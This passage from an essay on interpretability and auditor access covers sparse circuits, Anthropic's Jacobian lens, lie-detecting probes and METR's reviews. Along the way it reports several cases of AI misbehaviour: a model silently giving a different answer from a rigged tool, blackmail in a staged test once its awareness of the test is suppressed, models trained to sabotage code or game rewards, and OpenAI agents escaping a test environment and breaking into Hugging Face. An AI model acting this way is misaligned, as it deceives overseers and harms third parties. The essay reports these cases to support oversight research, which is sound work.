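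In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. But in most models, the function-vector heads also had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, so removing many induction heads will probably remove some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

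On Olsson and colleagues' score, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. So the 2022 measurements may well be right, but they don't explain few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished few-shot learning from the broader ability they chose to measure. They also suggested that induction heads could support few-shot learning, and later researchers often treated these heads as its main mechanism.

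Checkpoints alone would not have corrected this mistake. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so anyone who relied on timing would still have credited them with the finished model's few-shot ability. They may have caused the early improvement, but a different mechanism could sustain the ability in the finished model.

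Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a network learn the more complex one. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained without counting their errors on tokens that induction could predict, which reduced the pressure to learn copying. These models developed fewer and weaker induction heads and showed no sudden change, but they could still learn tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Induction heads therefore seem less important for learning such tasks than their timing had suggested. But some induction heads remained, so the experiment doesn't show that models can do without them.

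Olsson and colleagues trained their own models at Anthropic. Yin and Steinhardt, at the University of California, Berkeley, could study Pythia's training history because EleutherAI had published the checkpoints. Outsiders can also train small models themselves, but they usually have no checkpoints for the largest commercial models. Training one of those models again would be very expensive even for the company that built it.

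### Networks designed to be explained

An explanation of an ordinary network may leave out small contributions from many units. Trainers can reduce this problem by building a network with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

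The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then devised 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well with the rest of the network fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in dense models (ordinary models, with few zero weights) of similar overall accuracy. Removing the circuits from the full networks severely damaged performance on the tasks.

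In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a unit or a channel through which layers exchange numbers. One unit is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections in total, so a person can inspect them all.

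Another circuit let researchers correctly predict a mistake. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the network averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. In simplified form, one open bracket among ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the network should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. When the researchers made the lists longer, the full network made this mistake. So did dense models of similar ability, which suggests studying a sparse network can reveal weaknesses in ordinary ones.

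Sparse models are easier to explain, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. In a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could improve both by making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, but they found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

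The team has begun to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations into those of a dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. This is a steering experiment, so it doesn't show that the dense model normally uses the same circuit.

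A small, readable circuit can also misrepresent how a model works. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then searched for a circuit that would do a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, while correctly choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the search probably combined parts that normally do other things.

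In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every prompt used to search for circuits had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits gave the wrong pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it can't have been using that rule.

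Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. These circuits may also be less faithful than OpenAI's, because Drori set the parts outside them to zero instead of to their average values. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights instead of circuits and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, including one from OpenAI, could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes networks easier to explain, even if the search method is flawed.

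Outsiders can check much of this work because OpenAI released its sparse models, circuits and code. But they can't redesign a model that a company has already trained. They can only study it as it is or train a different one.

### Knowing whether someone altered the network

Someone who controls a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations mislead the people who inspect them. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images are not a reliable auditing tool for a regulator or other third party that did not train the model. They add that real photographs that activate a unit may not solve the problem, since the model's owner can manipulate that evidence too. They don't know whether anyone would do this in practice.

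Trainers who know they have not tampered with their network can dismiss this worry. Outsiders can't settle it by asking the trainers, because dishonest trainers would give the same answer as honest ones. Outsiders would have to observe the training or repeat it themselves.

Trainers may not know about every alteration either, because a supplier of training data could plant flaws like those in Casper and colleagues' experiment without telling them. Visualisations of an unaltered network can also mislead trainers, since Geirhos and colleagues' theorem limits what anyone can learn from a unit's highest and lowest points.

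### What trainers don't know

Trainers almost never understand how their own model works, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but the argument that they have an advantage doesn't depend on that understanding.

The language-switching case shows that a model's trainers can have evidence without knowing what it means. Anthropic had the faulty examples all along, but its researchers connected them with the problem only after the model had behaved strangely and the descriptions had suggested a cause. Nobody can read all of a large model's training data, so people need to know roughly what to look for. More data can make the search harder. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing experiment, some AI auditors missed the crucial documents because they were searching another part of the data.

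Steps 2 and 3 of the argument therefore work best when someone already has a few specific explanations to choose between. If trainers have not thought of the right explanation, their data and checkpoints may only help them choose the best of several wrong ones.

### Judging one's own model

Trainers also have a stake in the result. A company that sells a model benefits if strange behaviour turns out to have an innocent explanation, and researchers who invent a method benefit if it appears to work.

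In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported the result as 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Some latents related to deception were active, so the researchers checked whether the model was deliberately lying. They estimated which latents had influenced the answer and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, then relied more on its own answer than on the tool's. Anthropic called this a "more benign explanation".

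Descriptions of the activations mentioned deception at the false report but not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the lack of earlier references to deception is weak evidence for it, because in the team's blackmail test the descriptions omitted a suspicion even at words right next to where the model had written it down. The estimated influences are better evidence, but they explain only why the model wrote 491, not why it didn't mention that the tool had returned something else.

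None of this shows that Anthropic's researchers were biased, and they also published the less flattering finding that the model seemed to recognise its report as deceptive. But outsiders can't examine the model's activations, so they have to rely on the company's judgement here.

A similar problem affects the successful searches of the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two oddities that they traced to faulty examples, which is useful evidence that descriptions can help researchers find the cause of a behavior. A reader can't tell how often they help without knowing how many other guesses the researchers checked against the data and found to be wrong. Outside analysts can't reconstruct that record afterwards, but trainers could write down each guess before they search and publish the failures along with the successes.

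## What outside analysts find with more or less access

Outsiders can't reconstruct a company's record of wrong guesses, but they can test many of its other claims if they have enough access to the model. Auditors call it black-box access when they see only a model's answers, white-box access when they can see inside it, and grey-box access when they have something in between. The table splits these into finer levels, each normally including the ones above it.

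| Level | What the analyst gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The text or label the model returns | Testing predictions about behaviour |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible answer | Measuring small changes in the model's preferences |
| Activations | The numbers inside the model for a given input | Probes, labels and SAEs |
| Weights | The whole model | Ablation, patching, steering, saliency maps and feature visualisation |
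| Training data and checkpoints | The model's history | Searching for causes and watching abilities form |

A model's answers alone can refute an explanation of how it works. Wang and colleagues predicted from their circuit that repeating "Mary" would cause GPT-2 to make errors, and anyone who could send it a prompt could have checked. A company can also run its model itself and share the activations without sharing the weights. An analyst could then train a probe on the activations, but could ablate a unit only if the company agreed to run that experiment too.

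### A search for a hidden objective

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team that could only send the model prompts did not.

The successful team had both the weights and the data, so this comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The data may not be essential, since Anthropic's AI auditor sometimes found a planted motive without the data by using descriptions of activations, though it failed in most attempts.

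### Varying access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically. They trained probes to do three auditing jobs and varied how much of the model each probe had access to, how many queries it could use and how many weights it had. The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. Higher levels added its output probabilities or raw score, then its layers, one at a time from the output back towards the input.

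In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. If a classifier's average prediction is 0.60 for one group and 0.45 for the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probes were reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it without seeing inside the model.

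The second job, catching a dishonest developer, depended on access. Suppose an auditor asks how a classifier treats a particular loan applicant, and the developer secretly returns its response to a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. A bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show which applicant it is for. Probes that saw only these answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. The chance that they rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one was about 0.50. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last layer 0.06 and the first layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it retains details of the applicant that later layers discard.

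Even with everything visible, the average score was therefore only about 0.69. The developer in this experiment also did not try to forge activations. Goyal and colleagues expect forging many layers to be harder than forging an answer, but they note that an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the forgery.

For the third job, detecting lies, the researchers used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

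| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Replies and word probabilities | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, access to one layer with 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than access to no layers with 3,000, so extra data did not make up for the missing access. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Using only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about how much access auditors need could work for one model and fail for another.

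The researchers then tried the same probes on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as pretending not to know an answer. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. The score there was highest when the probes used only word probabilities, and modestly lower when they also used the layers. More training data also slightly worsened results on new lies, on average.

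Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned to detect signs of being told to lie, rather than of lying itself. More access gives a probe more such signs to learn. Tests on instructed lies alone would have made these probes look nearly perfect.

These experiments measure only what probes can detect. The researchers never ablated or patched anything, and they didn't vary access to training data, so the small gains from deeper layers don't show that an auditor could do the job without the weights. They also note that other auditing methods might do better with the same access.

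### An outside check of the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic made a broad claim about its models' internals in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the claim.

The lens turns an activation into a list of words that it makes the model more likely to write, either next or later in the text. To build it, researchers calculate how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final layer's activations at that position and every later one, t′. They average the results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

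J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read an activation h from that layer, they compute

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The researchers then look at the words with the highest scores.

Averaging across prompts separates a direction's general effect from its effect in one context. Suppose a small push along a direction changes the logit for "dog" by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 in three prompts, and the logit for "cat" by 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. The averages are 0.4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", so only "dog" belongs on the list, even though the push raises both logits equally in the first prompt.

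Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives several examples. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

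The researchers also deleted the most active of these directions throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems dropped to near zero. They concluded that Claude uses a small set of directions, which they call the J-space, to report on its own processing and to reason in steps, and that most of its processing happens outside that set. They acknowledge that the lens captures this structure only approximately. The basic version of the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

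One invited reviewer, an interpretability researcher, received a draft before publication. Claude's weights are not public, so the reviewer's team built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 short prompts. They reproduced several experiments and found that the method took little compute and was fairly easy to copy. Results from a quick trial on a Qwen model with 397 billion weights also looked reasonable, though the team didn't check them closely.

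The reviewer also looked for other explanations. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", Claude might work out "France" and then recall its capital, or it might combine a general "Frenchness" direction with a "capital city" direction and reach "Paris" in one step. If it does the latter, swapping out "France" in the middle layers should work about as well as swapping out "Paris", because both contain the same Frenchness. Swapping "France" worked much better, which favours the two-step explanation.

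On some of the Qwen prompts the reviewer examined, however, the two swaps worked about equally well. Although the method carried over to Qwen, the evidence against this rival explanation only partly did. The reviewer still accepted the two-step explanation for Claude, partly because of Anthropic's follow-up experiments, which an outsider could suggest but not run.

The reviewer also found the arithmetic results persuasive. The intermediate values in a calculation appeared in separate groups of layers, in the expected order. Anthropic found the same groups when it computed the directions as differences between average activations, so the pattern does not depend on the lens.

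The reviewer was more doubtful about an experiment on blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails anyone in a staged scenario that tempts it to do so, and the lens shows "fake" and "fictional" while the model reads the scenario. When Anthropic's researchers switched off the directions for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. They took this as a sign that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. But switching off the direction for "fake" may simply stop the model from writing "fake", and what it writes affects what it does next. The reviewer still expected some real effect, because the unaltered model had avoided blackmail even when it wrote nothing about a test.

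Anthropic had also tried the lens on models trained to misbehave. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" in a model trained to write sabotaged code, but nothing similar in an unmodified model. In a second misbehaving model, trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring system, it showed "reward" and "bias". The reviewer was impressed by the second case as a source of ideas for an investigator. But training a model to misbehave in one narrow way may fill its activations with that subject, which would make the subject easier to detect than in an ordinary model.

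The reviewer judged the lens good for suggesting explanations but less good for confirming them, and expected some false positives. A commenter on the review tested a public version of the lens on a small Qwen model with a planted habit of silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting the habit, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that counted words, but this gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The test was informal and covered only one behaviour, but the comparison with a simple classifier makes the lens's score meaningful.

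The reviewer's team also reported a new finding about Qwen, which has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The lens often showed these tokens on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that at first looked like prose. When the team pushed the activations away from these phrases, the model became worse at recognising the context. The team describes the result as preliminary and has not ruled out that the push just disrupted the model.

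### What independence adds

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence to mean that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Independence helps interpretability mainly by letting outsiders choose which claims to test. A company may have no reason to run the comparison with a random network or simple classifier that would make its own method look unimpressive.

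Open models have made many such tests possible. Using these models, Heap and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones, Chanin and colleagues discovered feature absorption, and Yin and Steinhardt corrected an earlier claim about induction heads. Anthropic had released its autoencoders for open models, so Lek and colleagues could check them.

Companies that train models have published their own failures, as Google DeepMind did with its SAE probes and Anthropic did with its descriptions of activations. But in these cases the company decided what to test and whether to publish. Even the reviewer of the Jacobian lens was invited, although they were free to publish doubts.

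### Evidence that readers can't see

Outsiders need a company's permission to see almost anything beyond the answers its strongest commercial models give. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had more of this access than most. Its work for Anthropic is mainly about risk rather than circuits, but it shows how much a conclusion can depend on evidence a company keeps private.

As part of its case about misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that the company doesn't know about. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but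 mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions during the company's checks.

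That same month, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team works in the company's offices, on its equipment. This gave METR better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material.

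In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The evaluators could disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions, but readers could not judge who was right. This is a serious loss because, as METR acknowledges, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

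Other investigators have had much less access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not have run even the simplest test in the table of access levels on it. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public.

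### What more openness would repair

Some models are fully open, including Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Anyone can study their whole training history or repeat someone else's experiment without asking permission. These models remove most of the advantage that people who train models have over outside analysts in developing and testing methods.

Experiments on open models can't settle a claim about a particular commercial model. The champagne prompts gave different results in Claude and Qwen, and the lie detectors needed different access on Gemma and Mistral. A method's failure on an open model is still a good reason to doubt it elsewhere, but its success doesn't show that it has given the right answer about Claude. Even when nothing is secret, analysts still have to work out what to look for, and several explanations may remain.

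Proposals for closed models therefore concentrate on matching access to the task. Goyal and colleagues cite a scheme by Charnock and colleagues that covers access to the model, training data and safety information, as well as the time available for an evaluation. They suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate, with more queries making up for less access. That would work for measuring how a classifier treats two groups, but not for catching a developer who substitutes answers, because answers alone didn't help there, however many were collected.

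Evaluators with employee-like access could check a company's interpretation against its training data, which outsiders most often lack. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A repeatable test would let a second team with the same access find the first team's mistakes, even if the public never saw the data.

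Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that trusted evaluators are not enough and that the evidence should be public. The science of these risks is young and has no settled ways to measure them, and it can't develop standards if people must rely on judgments they can't inspect. The same applies to interpretability, where outside readers found many of the errors by rerunning published analyses. Anthropic replies that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, and gives training information as an example. But people would need training information to check explanations like the one for Claude's replies in Russian.
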